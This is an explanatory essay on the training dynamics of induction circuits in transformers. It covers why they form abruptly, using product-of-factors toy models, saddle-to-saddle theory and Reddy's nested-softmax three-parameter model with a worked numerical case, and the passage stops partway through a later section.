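# Toy models of why induction circuits form abruptly

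## The induction circuit and what needs explaining

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind present-day language models. Training adjusts its weights so that it predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Once trained, it can also use information in the text it is processing to predict better, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, if an unfamiliar name occurred two paragraphs ago, the model predicts that name better the second time.

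In the simplest case, a language model continues a repeated pattern. Given A B … A, where A and B are any two pieces of text, it predicts B. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced this ability to a pair of components that work together, called the induction circuit. They found that the circuit forms suddenly, after a stretch of training in which the ability hardly improves. Researchers have tried to explain this suddenness with several small mathematical models that replace millions of weights with a handful of numbers.

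### Tokens, attention and the loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers known as the residual stream, for each token position. This vector initially encodes the token and, in many designs, its position. Each layer then reads the vectors and adds to them rather than overwriting them, so later layers can read what earlier ones added.

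Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. An attention head computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. The query at position *i* and the key at position *j* give a score, their dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values:

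$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l\le i}e^{q_i\cdot k_l}}$$

The sums include only positions up to *i*, so the model can't use the text it has to predict. Queries and keys are computed from the residual stream using two learned matrices. Only the product of these matrices affects the score, so theorists often replace them with a single merged key-query matrix.

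The softmax responds very unevenly to increases in a score. With 100 positions and equal scores, each position gets 1% of the weight. Raising one score by 1 increases its share to about 3%, while raising it by 3 gives about 17%, by 5 gives 60%, and by 7 gives 92%. An untrained head therefore returns roughly a plain average of everything before it, and a small preference for the right position barely changes that.

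The loss measures how bad the model's predictions are. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and training lowers the average of this quantity. The loss is measured in nats, and a drop of one nat means the model gives the right token about 2.7 times the probability it gave before.

### The circuit in three steps

Take the text "Mrs Dursley … Mrs" and suppose that each word is one token, so that A is "Mrs" and B is "Dursley".

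An early layer contains a previous-token head, whose attention scores at every position favour the position just before it. At "Dursley", the head therefore puts nearly all its attention weight on "Mrs" and copies the identity of "Mrs" into the residual stream at "Dursley". That position now holds information about both tokens.

In a later layer, the induction head acts at the second "Mrs". Its query encodes the current token, and each key encodes the predecessor copied to that position, so the best match is at "Dursley", whose predecessor was "Mrs".

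Finally, the induction head copies the identity of "Dursley" into the residual stream at the second "Mrs", and the network's last matrix turns that into a higher probability for "Dursley" as the next token.

The standard description of this circuit comes from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues' *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They stress that the matching step is odd because the attended token's own identity is "quite irrelevant" to whether the head attends to it, and matters only for what the head copies. They also found signs in GPT-2 of a different mechanism, in which the early head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their position, and the later head attends one position later. Mathematical work on why the circuit forms abruptly has mostly dealt with the standard, previous-token version.

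That version appears in trained weights. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head each, to give the label of a queried item after a list of item–label pairs. When they rewrote its matrices in terms of tokens and positions, each had one dominant stripe, apart from some noise. The stripe in the first layer attends to the preceding position, the one in the second layer matches on the retrieved token, and the one at the end reads out the retrieved label directly.

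Each of these parts helps little on its own. A perfect previous-token head doesn't change the predictions for repeated patterns unless a later head reads the copied predecessors. A matching head without a previous-token head has almost nothing to match, since every position then holds a blurred average of what came before it. An output step without the other two can only raise the probability of tokens that are common in the text so far. Muşat and colleagues point out that this does help slightly, because the average over the context includes the right answer, diluted by everything else. This small benefit matters for how training gets started.

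Two layers are necessary for a similar reason. A head computes its score from the contents of two positions, and before any attention, the position of "Dursley" contains no information about "Mrs". In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer can do the task only if its size (heads times vector length times bits of precision) grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. An exponentially smaller two-layer transformer is sufficient.

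### What the 2022 study observed

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. The small ones had one to six layers, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The researchers scored in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. Early in training, the loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the later token. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this gap rose to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of training in small and large models alike. The researchers report that over 75% of the final in-context learning forms in this window. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

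The induction heads themselves appeared in the same window. The measure for them is the prefix-matching score. The experimenter draws *n* random tokens, repeats the sequence once, and records how much attention each token in the second copy pays to the token after its first occurrence:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

A score of 1 means the head always attends to the right place. Random tokens make this a clean test because general knowledge of language doesn't help predict them.

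The ordinary training loss also has a small bump in this window, where it falls more steeply than just before or after. This is the only such bump in the whole curve. Over the same window, the last token of "The Dursleys", a recurring phrase in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, became much easier to predict. The first mention of "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then, and the model now expected it again. We would expect this error from a newly formed copying mechanism.

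One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the matching, one-layer models gained the ability too.

Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, and all models on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order, so a quirk of the data could in principle explain why they changed at the same point in training. Small models trained on a different dataset did show the same change, however. No scheduled change in the training settings seemed to explain the timing either, although the small models' learning rate was still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens. The study's larger claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in big models, rests mainly on correlation. Studying why the heads form abruptly doesn't require settling that claim, since the prefix-matching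 scores track the heads directly.

Newer work still finds the sudden rise. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch under many settings. The prefix-matching score and three related measures jumped at about the same time, except with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which were too short for induction heads to form. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) uses the transition as a reference point for the timing of other abilities in models of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters. The starkest figures come from Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author paper without peer review, which examines saved checkpoints of Pythia, a public family of language models. Between consecutive checkpoints at 1.07 billion and about 2.1 billion tokens, the best induction score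 rose from 0.019 to 0.93, and the advantage on repeated random text rose from 0.022 to 9.7 nats.

### Global and in-context statistics

Before the induction circuit forms, a language model learns global n-gram statistics, which are the frequencies of short token sequences over the whole training set, and stores them in its weights. For example, it learns that "Los" usually comes before "Angeles". These statistics apply to every text, and a one-layer model can learn them.

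In-context statistics are counts within the current sequence. An in-context unigram statistic describes single tokens, for example that "Dursley" makes up an unusually large share of the tokens in one paragraph. An in-context bigram statistic describes the next token given the current one, for example that "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times "Mrs" occurred in that paragraph. The weights cannot store either fact in advance, because the next text will have other names. Theorists use the term "statistical induction head" for an induction head that averages over all earlier matches and so outputs the in-context bigram frequencies.

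In a language model, the total loss keeps falling while the model learns global statistics, so only a measure of copying shows a plateau. Designers of toy tasks draw new associations for every sequence, which makes global statistics useless for prediction, so the loss itself shows the delay. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), for instance, trains a small transformer whose loss drops suddenly to near zero, with 99.99% accuracy, just as the induction circuits form. A toy model that fits this curve explains a plateau in a setting designed to have nothing else to learn. We need separate evidence to tell whether the explanation also holds for ordinary text, where global statistics compete for the same weights.

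### How abrupt is abrupt?

Olsson and colleagues called the episode a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. "Abrupt transition" is a safer name, because a phase transition in the strict physical sense involves a critical value of some quantity, which a fast improvement need not have. A transition is abrupt if the fall in loss is short compared with the plateau before it. Both lengths depend on which quantity one tracks and how one measures training time.

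Accuracy is the most misleading measure. Aoyama and colleagues note that if the right token climbs from last place among 50,257 candidates to second place, accuracy does not change. In their runs, accuracy rose a little after the right token's average rank improved. Some sudden abilities in the literature are artefacts of this sort, but not all are. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also list sharp transitions in continuous measures and in internal representations. They warn that behaviour and internal mechanism need not change together, and that gradual improvements in many heads can add up to a sharp overall change.

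How abrupt the change looks also depends on the time axis. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens fills 2.5% of a linear axis that ends at 100 billion tokens, where it looks like a cliff. It fills 6% of a logarithmic axis from one million to 100 billion. But the window is as long as the entire plateau before it, so by the definition above the change is hardly abrupt. The large models' snapshots can't show how fast the change was, because the researchers saved only 14 or 15 per model, at least a factor of two apart, and a much faster change would have looked the same. Howe's Pythia figures have the same limitation. The small models have 200 evenly spaced snapshots, which show the shape better. The evidence for a short fall is strongest in these models and in toy tasks.

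Aoyama and colleagues found that with larger batches, meaning more text per weight update, induction heads appear after fewer updates but more tokens, so whether they seem to form earlier or later depends on which is counted. Changing the horizontal axis does not always make an abrupt transition look gradual, though. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports that a different transition, the onset of grammatical attention patterns in models that fill in blanked-out words, remained abrupt when plotted against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point or the length of the path they had travelled.

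### Three questions and three numbers

Models learn to copy abruptly after a plateau, even though repeated patterns occur in their training text from the first batch onwards. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) estimated which training examples contributed most to induction heads in small Pythia models. Examples with heavy repetition, such as LaTeX and XML code, stood out, and removing them delayed the heads. These examples were spread evenly over the analysed part of training, with no cluster at the moment of the jump. Since the supply of useful data was steady, the sudden change suggests that something in the network slows early progress.

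A model has to show why progress speeds up once it has begun, and by how much. A long delay could just as well end in an equally long, gentle decline in the loss.

Results so far differ on the order in which the parts of the induction circuit appear. In Howe's Pythia data, the previous-token score had already reached 0.37 at a checkpoint where the induction score was still near zero. In the mathematical model of Muşat and colleagues, attention to the previous token is the last part to reach full strength. These are different measurements, so the results don't outright contradict each other, but a theory that explains the delay and predicts the wrong order has probably identified the wrong cause.

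To work on these questions, theorists give each step of the circuit a single number for its strength. The letters *p*, *m* and *o* serve for previous token, matching and output. Muşat and colleagues state that their three quantities correspond exactly to those in an earlier model by Gautam Reddy, from 2023, though the Greek letters clash:

| Number | What it measures | Muşat and colleagues | Reddy |
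|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | strength of first-layer attention to the preceding token | α₃ | β₁ |
| *m* | strength of second-layer attention to positions whose copied predecessor matches the current token | β₂ | α |
| *o* | strength with which the retrieved token becomes a prediction | γ₃ | ξ |

The numbers *p* and *m* are each added to the correct position's score inside a softmax, so the uneven response described earlier applies to both. The number *o* multiplies what the second layer retrieves.

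Actual training moves the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the loss on a sample of data. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, and in this setting theorists usually also average over all possible data, which removes the noise. Training then becomes three equations, with *L* for the loss and *t* for training time:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial p},\qquad \frac{dm}{dt}=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial m},\qquad \frac{do}{dt}=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial o}$$

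Each number grows at a rate equal to the rate at which increasing it would lower the loss at that moment. The three equations are coupled because the benefit of increasing any one of *p*, *m* and *o* depends on the current values of the other two. A number's emergence time is the time at which it first passes a stated threshold, which Muşat and colleagues set at one half.

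## Why a product of learned parts gives a plateau and then a fast rise

The induction circuit has three parts, and each helps little without the other two. A product behaves the same way: if two of three numbers are near zero, changing the third barely changes the result. Take a model whose whole output *u* is the product of *n* learned numbers, and train it to output 1:

$$u=x_1x_2\cdots x_n,\qquad L=\tfrac12(1-u)^2$$

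This model has no tokens or attention, so we can't learn anything specific to transformers from it. But we can work out its whole course of training by hand and see how much of the plateau comes from multiplication alone.

### One, two and three factors

Gradient flow then gives, for each number:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=(1-u)\prod_{j\neq i}x_j$$

The bracket is the remaining error. The product after it contains every factor except *x*ᵢ, so each number's speed depends on the size of the others. If all of them start at the same small value ε, they stay equal, and a single equation covers them all:

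$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x^{\,n-1}\,(1-x^n)$$

Let ε be 0.01. With one factor the speed is 1 − *x*, which is highest at the start, so there is no plateau.

With two factors, *x* at first grows in proportion to its own size, which means exponentially. The output follows a logistic curve, the familiar S-shape:

$$u(t)=\frac{1}{1+(1/\varepsilon^2-1)\,e^{-2t}}$$

With three factors, each factor *x* initially grows at a rate of *x*², so a factor at 0.01 grows by only 0.0001 per unit of time. While *x* is small, it is close to 1/(100 − *t*). After 50 time units, each factor has only doubled, to 0.02. After 90 units, each has reached 0.1, but the output is still only 0.001 and the loss has dropped from 0.500 to 0.499. Almost all of the drop in loss happens in the next ten units.

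| Factors | Time to 10% of target | Time to 90% | Rise from 10% to 90% | Time to 10% if ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.29 | 2.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3.51 | 5.70 | 2.20 | 5.81 |
| 3 | 97.96 | 99.97 | 2.01 | 997.96 |

The rise takes about two time units in every row, and only the wait differs. Integrating the equation up to an output of 10% gives, for small ε,

$$T_2\approx\ln\frac1\varepsilon-1.10,\qquad T_3\approx\frac1\varepsilon-2.04$$

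Reducing the starting value tenfold therefore adds 2.3 units to the wait with two factors, but makes the wait ten times as long with three. For more than two factors, the leading term of the wait is 1/((*n* − 2)ε^(*n*−2)), so the wait with four factors starting at 0.01 would be about 5,000 units.

Three factors give a clearly abrupt transition, with a wait almost 50 times as long as the rise. With two factors, the wait is only 1.6 times as long as the rise, so the transition is hardly abrupt. Two factors would have to start at about 10⁻¹⁰ for the wait to be ten times as long as the rise. Multiplication alone therefore doesn't fully explain the abruptness, which also depends on how many parts there are and how small they are at the start.

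### The saddle point at the origin

With two or more factors, the point where they are all zero is a saddle point. The gradient there is zero, but increasing all the factors together lowers the loss.

For two factors, the loss near the origin is approximately ½ − *x*₁*x*₂. It falls if both numbers rise and goes up if they move in opposite directions. The slope is proportional to the distance from the origin, so the escape is exponential. For three factors, the loss is approximately ½ − *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, which is much flatter. Halving the distance from the origin cuts the slope to a quarter.

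Suppose that one of the three factors is already at 1 and stays there. The other two then follow the two-factor equation exactly, and the wait falls from 98 units to 3.5. If two are in place, the last takes only 0.1 units. So no single part is hard to learn, and the wait is long because all three must be learned from near zero at the same time. Researchers can test this in a real network by clamping one part of the circuit in its finished state and letting the rest train.

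The factors can start at 0.01 even though real networks don't start with all their weights near zero, because each factor stands for the strength of one particular pattern in a large matrix. A random vector of length 1 has a component of about 0.1 along any given direction if it has 100 entries, and about 0.01 if it has 10,000. A merged key-query matrix for vectors with 100 entries has 10,000 entries, so weights of ordinary size can contain very little of the pattern that the circuit needs.

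### From numbers to networks

The mathematics goes back to work on deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies by a matrix, so the whole network multiplies its input by a product of matrices. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, split the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, or modes, each with a strength *s*. With uncorrelated inputs and suitably arranged starting weights, each mode trains independently of the others. In a network with two weight matrices, a mode obeys the two-factor equations with target *s*:

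$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab)$$

Here *a* and *b* are the mode's strengths in the two matrices, *s* is its strength in the data, and τ is one over the learning rate. Learning the mode takes roughly (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/*u*₀), where *u*₀ is the starting value of the product *ab*. A mode half as strong takes about twice as long, so the wait depends partly on the data. If several modes have clearly different strengths, the loss falls in steps.

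The special starting weights are a restriction, but simulations from small random weights stayed close to the predicted curves. A nonlinear network on the same task also did, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem. *Position* (2025) describes a later success by Nam and colleagues. They fitted a product model to how a nonlinear two-layer network learned the first of several skills, and the model then matched how the network learned the others. The skills were parity puzzles, in which the network has to tell whether a few chosen bits contain an odd number of ones.

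Adding layers doesn't always slow training. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Saxe and colleagues found that deeper networks learned more slowly when their weights started as ordinary random matrices, but not when they started as random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices also preserves lengths, whereas a long product of ordinary random matrices shrinks most directions to almost nothing. The slowdown came from the small starting product, as in the scalar model.

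### Merged and separate keys and queries

Attention also multiplies learned matrices, and theorists can change the number of factors unintentionally. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) removed the softmax, used the raw scores as attention weights, and compared two ways of writing the same layer.

Their task was in-context linear regression. Each sequence lists pairs of an input vector *x* and a number *y*, where *y* is a weighted sum of the entries of *x*. These weights are new for every sequence, so the network has to infer them from the pairs to predict the *y* for a final query *x*. Each *x* arrives at the same position as its *y*, so the network needs only one layer and no previous-token head. The results are therefore evidence about the product mechanism, but not directly about the induction circuit.

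Let β be the average of *y* times *x* over the context, and *x*_q the query. With the key and query matrices merged into one matrix *U* per head, or kept apart as a single vector *k* and a single vector *q*, the prediction is

$$\hat y_{\text{merged}}=\sum_i v_i\,\beta^{\top}U_i\,x_q,\qquad \hat y_{\text{separate}}=\sum_i v_i\,(\beta^{\top}k_i)(q_i^{\top}x_q)$$

where *v* is the head's value weight. Merged heads have two learned factors and separate heads have three.

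The merged network's loss had one plateau and one abrupt drop. Gradient flow can stop only at the origin or at the final solution, and the time it spends near the origin grows with the logarithm of one over the size of the starting weights, as it does with two factors.

The separate network had as many drops as the input had dimensions. In one experiment, the inputs had four dimensions, with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 along four perpendicular directions. The loss began at 1 and, by the paper's formula, should level off at about 0.64, 0.38, 0.21 and finally 0.14, which the simulations matched well. At each drop, one head learned one more direction, starting with the largest variance. On the plateaus in between, the network did a cruder form of regression, using only the directions it had learned so far. In the next head to learn, the value weight grows as

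$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt}=\lambda^2v^2-c\,\lambda^3v^5$$

where λ is the variance along the new direction and *c* approaches 1 for long contexts. Apart from the constants, this is the three-factor equation, *x*² − *x*⁵. The wait is inversely proportional to the starting value and to λ². From the same start, a head learning the direction with variance 0.1 therefore waits 16 times as long as one learning the direction with variance 0.4.

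Both networks end up with the same solution, so their final predictions can't be used to tell how each was trained. When Zhang and colleagues put the softmax back, the merged version still had one drop in loss and the separate version still had several, although training between those drops slowed without stopping completely.

Real heads lie between these extremes because their key and query matrices have many rows, so each head has many *k*–*q* pairs sharing one set of value weights. With eight input dimensions, one pair per head gave eight clear plateaus, two pairs gave four, and four pairs gave two. Once a head's value weight has grown, each further pair in that head has only two factors that must still grow from near zero, so the wait scales with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. In practice, the number of heads times the number of pairs per head usually equals the vector length, and from this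 pattern we would expect roughly one plateau per head.

For theories of the induction circuit, this means that merging the key and query matrices in its two attention layers is safe for predicting which solution training reaches, but risky for predicting how long training takes. A plateau formula derived with merged matrices may have the wrong dependence on the starting weights, and it may miss intermediate plateaus. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites the finding by Zhang and colleagues but still uses a merged matrix. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) merges the two matrices and also fixes the value matrix, which leaves a single learned factor and therefore, by the arithmetic above, no plateau.

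Plateaus also require small starting weights. In both versions of linear attention, larger starting weights shortened the plateaus, and with the largest the loss decayed smoothly from the first step. Zhang and colleagues note that the starting weights used in practice often fall between these extremes, and that their own intermediate runs looked like a mixture of plateaus and smooth decay, as do the language-model curves of Olsson and colleagues.

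### Many candidates and a series of saddles

A transformer layer has many heads, and any of them might become the induction head. Having more candidates shortens the wait because the largest starting value among them is likely to be higher. Suppose there are 100 candidate products, each with its own starting value drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. The largest of the 100 will typically be about 0.025. With three factors, the wait for that candidate is about 38 units, compared with 98 for one that starts at 0.01.

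With three factors, the leader also ends up far ahead of the other candidates. When it starts to rise sharply, at around *t* = 40, a candidate that began at 0.01 has reached only 0.017. With two factors, there is no clear winner, because all candidates grow by the same percentage per unit of time. When the leader has grown from 0.025 to about 1, the candidate that began at 0.01 is already near 0.4.

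*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) develops this into a general theory and calls the three-factor kind of growth "rich-get-richer". In its simulations, adding heads to linear attention shortened the plateaus, while adding neurons to an ordinary linear network changed little. Making all the patterns in the data equally strong removed every plateau except the first in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in linear attention, where the heads still differ in their starting values.

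The theory also explains why one plateau can follow another. Suppose a small network is at a point where its gradient is zero. A larger network with the same weights, and with its spare neurons or heads set to zero, also has zero gradient. This point is usually a saddle for the larger network, because the spare units could still improve the fit. Training from small weights can move from one such saddle to the next, bringing one or a few new units into use each time, which researchers call saddle-to-saddle learning. On each plateau the network behaves like a smaller one. A merged linear-attention layer has no later plateaus because a single head can express the full solution.

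The proofs cover much less than this picture suggests. Zhang and colleagues analyse training only for networks with two layers of weights, and their argument that training follows the path between saddles is partly heuristic. They expect that it generally does not follow this path in some networks, including two-layer tanh networks. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study deep nonlinear networks, but only their escape from the first saddle, at the origin. They show that in the best escape direction a single pattern tends to dominate each of the deeper layers. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has yet established that deeper networks learn saddle-to-saddle throughout training. The induction circuit needs two attention layers, so the existing proofs do not cover it.

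The plateau also depends on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, a simplified relative of the recent optimiser Muon. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns one pattern at a time and needs a time proportional to 1/*s* to leave each saddle. Spectral descent learns all the patterns at once and does not pass through the saddles. A theory based on gradient flow can therefore predict a plateau that another optimiser would avoid.

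### What the bare product leaves out

In the product model, a part with strength zero transmits nothing, but an attention head with no preference for the right position still gives it as much attention as any other position. *p* and *m* also each act through a softmax, with the first softmax nested inside the second, so their product only roughly approximates the circuit.

The bare product represents the training data only through its target of 1. In deep linear networks and linear attention, *s* and λ relate the length of the plateau to measurable properties of the training data. The bare product has no such quantity for copying, so it gives no way to calculate how the plateau changes when the context doubles in length or repeated patterns become rarer in the training text.

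The product model also leaves out partial solutions. During its plateau, it has learned essentially nothing, and its loss is where it started. A transformer on its plateau may already favour tokens that are common in the current sequence. This partial solution lowers the plateau's loss and provides a gradient that makes the output step grow before the other parts are ready.

The product model's most testable weakness is its prediction about the order of learning. The three factors are interchangeable, and under gradient flow the difference between the squares of any two stays constant. If one starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, their squares always differ by 0.0003, so the factors themselves differ by only about 0.0003 when they are near one half, and they reach that value at almost the same time. The model therefore predicts that all three parts of the circuit form together. Even allowing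 for the difference between attention scores and parameters, this is hard to reconcile with Howe's Pythia data, in which the previous-token score rose well before the induction score.

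## A three-parameter model with nested softmax functions

In 2023, Gautam Reddy, a physicist at Princeton, proposed a model that restores the attention formulas. It uses the same three strengths, *p*, *m* and *o*, but each now acts through a softmax. The loss depends on the length of the context and the number of possible answers. The model also has an easy partial solution, which gets training started.

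### The task and the network

Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, first trained a small transformer to label an item from examples. Each sequence lists *N* items, each followed by its label, and ends with a query item that the network has to label. The query belongs to the same class as one of the items shown. The standard setting has *N* = 8 pairs and *C* = 32 possible labels. Items are random vectors, and two items of the same class are near copies. The sequence starts at a random place within a longer window, so the network has to learn to attend one position back rather than rely on fixed positions.

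A network could solve this task without an induction circuit by memorising every class's label in its weights. To study in-context learning, Reddy mixed in sequences with new classes and random labels, where memorising could not help. In one typical run, these sequences made up 80% of the training data.

The transformer had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier that turned the final vector into a label. Reddy ran every experiment six times, with different random starting weights and data each time. Accuracy on new classes rose slowly and then jumped to 100%.

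### What changed before the jump and what changed during it

Reddy tracked four quantities through training, which he calls progress measures, each averaged over 1,000 test sequences.

| Measure | Slow phase | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the network names some label from the context | rises | already high |
| Second-layer attention from the query to all *N* labels together | rises | already raised |
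| First-layer attention from each token to the one before it | no clear pattern | appears |
| Second-layer attention from the query to the correct label | no clear pattern | appears |

In the slow phase, the network learns to guess among the eight labels in its context. This raises its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8 and doesn't require knowing which label belongs to which item. The last two measures are characteristic of the induction circuit, and they appear together at the jump. When Reddy aligned the six runs at the point where accuracy passed 50%, the curves nearly coincided.

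Other networks also plateau while guessing among the labels in the context. The task in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* has five possible labels, two of which appear in each context, and the loss plateaus at log 2, the value for an even guess between those two. The paper also points out that progress measures only show which quantities rise together. We can't tell from the curves alone whether guessing among the context labels helps the circuit form or merely happens first.

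### Down to two attention parameters

To find out, Reddy replaced both attention layers with short formulas and left the classifier as it was. Each token now has two compartments, one for its own content and one that starts empty, the buffer. The first layer fills the buffer with a weighted average of the tokens so far, in which the preceding token has score *p* and all others have score zero. The second layer compares the query with every buffer and multiplies the match by *m*. A third number adds the same bonus to the score of every label position, whether or not the label is the right one. (Reddy calls this third number β₂, which has nothing to do with the β₂ of Muşat and colleagues.)

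When these three parameters and the classifier were trained together, all four measures behaved much as they did in the full network. But the jump came sooner, so the slow phase was shorter.

Reddy then fixed the label bonus at zero, so the query could no longer favour labels over items in general. The two signature measures still rose as before, and the jump remained. The extra attention to labels that builds up in the full network is therefore not necessary for the circuit to form. This rules out two possible causal chains, one in which attention to labels leads directly to the circuit, and one in which guessing leads to attention to labels and then to the circuit. Guessing could still lead directly to the circuit.

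Like the full network, the version with only *p* and *m* also relied more on the context when there were more classes to memorise, when items of the same class varied more, and when the query's class appeared several times in the sequence. This supports the reduction fairly strongly, since Reddy did not design the two numbers to reproduce those effects.

### Deriving the loss

The classifier still has thousands of weights. The last simplification replaces it with a single number, *o*, and we can then write down the whole loss.

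Start with the second layer. The sequence has 2*N* + 1 tokens. Let the correct label have score *y* and all other tokens score zero. The correct label then receives attention *a*, and each other token receives *b*:

$$a=\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N},\qquad b=\frac{1}{e^{y}+2N}$$

The classifier holds one vector for each of the *C* labels and scores a label by the dot product of its vector with whatever the second layer retrieved. Assume that all labels are alike, so that each classifier vector overlaps with its own label by one amount and with any other label by another. The number *o* is the difference between these two overlaps. The correct label's score then exceeds that of any other label in the context by *z* = *o*(*a* − *b*), and that of any label absent from the context by *z*′ = *oa*. There are *N* − 1 labels of the first kind and *C* − *N* of the second. Putting the scores through a softmax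 and taking the negative logarithm gives

$$L=\log\left(1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(C-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

$$z=o\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N},\qquad z'=o\,\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N},\qquad y=m\,\frac{e^{p}}{e^{p}+N}$$

The formula for *y* comes from the first layer. Its fraction is the correct label's attention to the item just before it, and therefore also that item's share of the label's buffer. The number of competing tokens depends on the label's position, from one for the first label to 15 for the eighth, but Reddy uses the average, *N*, throughout.

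The three softmax functions are nested. The score *y* contains the first layer's softmax, which *p* controls. The second layer's softmax turns *y* into attention, and the classifier's softmax turns the product of attention and *o* into a probability.

For example, with *N* = 8, the second layer puts half of its attention on the correct label when e^*y* = 16, so *y* = 2.77. Reaching that value requires an *m* of about 25 if *p* = 0, because the first layer then passes on only a ninth of the item, but an *m* of only about 2.8 if *p* is large. With *m* = 5, the correct label gets about 10% of the attention if *p* = 0 and about 90% if *p* is large, compared with 6% in an untrained network.

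### A worked case

Now let all three numbers start at exactly zero, with *N* = 8 and *C* = 32. The bare product of three factors would stay there forever. Here every label is equally likely at first, so the loss is log 32 = 3.47, and one of the three slopes is not zero:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o}=-\frac{C-N}{C(2N+1)}=-\frac{24}{544}=-0.044,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial m}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial p}=0$$

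The untrained second layer averages over the context, so its output contains a little of each of the eight labels and none of the other 24. Raising *o* makes the classifier favour those eight labels. While *y* = 0, *z* is also zero, so the model can't distinguish between the eight, and raising *o* alone can reduce the loss only to log 8 = 2.08.

Once *o* is above zero, *m* has a slope as well, because a better match now improves the prediction. Near the start, *m* grows at about 0.006*o* per unit of time. And once *m* is above zero, *p* begins to grow. Following the gradient-flow equations numerically gives roughly these values:

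| Time | *o* | *m* | *p* | First-layer attention to preceding token | Second-layer attention to correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11% | 6% | 3.5 |
| 40 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 11% | 6% | 3.4 |
| 80 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 16% | 7% | 3.3 |
| 90 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 25% | 8% | 3.2 |
| 95 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 43% | 14% | 2.9 |
| 97 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 64% | 29% | 2.2 |
| 99 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 84% | 67% | 0.6 |

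In the first 90 units the loss falls by about 0.3, and in the next nine by about 2.6. Each parameter has made the others more effective. During training, the fraction that multiplies *m* grows from a ninth, and the fraction that multiplies *o* from a seventeenth, both to nearly one. Reddy describes the result as a cliff in the loss landscape, where *o* rises slowly along nearly flat ground until it reaches the edge, and then *m* and *p* grow fast together.

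In this run the loss doesn't plateau at 2.08, the loss from guessing among the context labels. It falls quickly past that value because the abrupt drop comes when *o* is only about 5, and *o* alone would have to reach about 50 to bring the loss down to 2.2. Guessing among the context labels therefore starts the other two parameters changing long before the guesses are good. Reddy's reduced network also made its abrupt transition early, whereas the full network got better at guessing first. The formula therefore explains a slow start followed by a fast drop better than it explains a long plateau at the guessing loss.

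In this worked case, the previous-token parameter *p* is learned last, but the attention pattern it produces forms before the second-layer one. Taking one half as the threshold, *o* passes it at about time 11, *m* at 60 and *p* at 81. First-layer attention to the preceding token reaches 50% at about time 96, some two units before second-layer attention to the correct label does. Howe measured attention in Pythia, and there too the previous-token score rose before the induction score. The mismatch between the theories and those data is therefore smaller than the parameters alone suggest, though the lead in this worked case is short.

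### Removing the easy first step

If guessing among the context labels starts the process, then learning should be harder when guessing can't help. Reddy tested this by setting *C* = *N* = 8, so that every sequence contains every label exactly once and knowing which labels are in the context doesn't help predict the right one.

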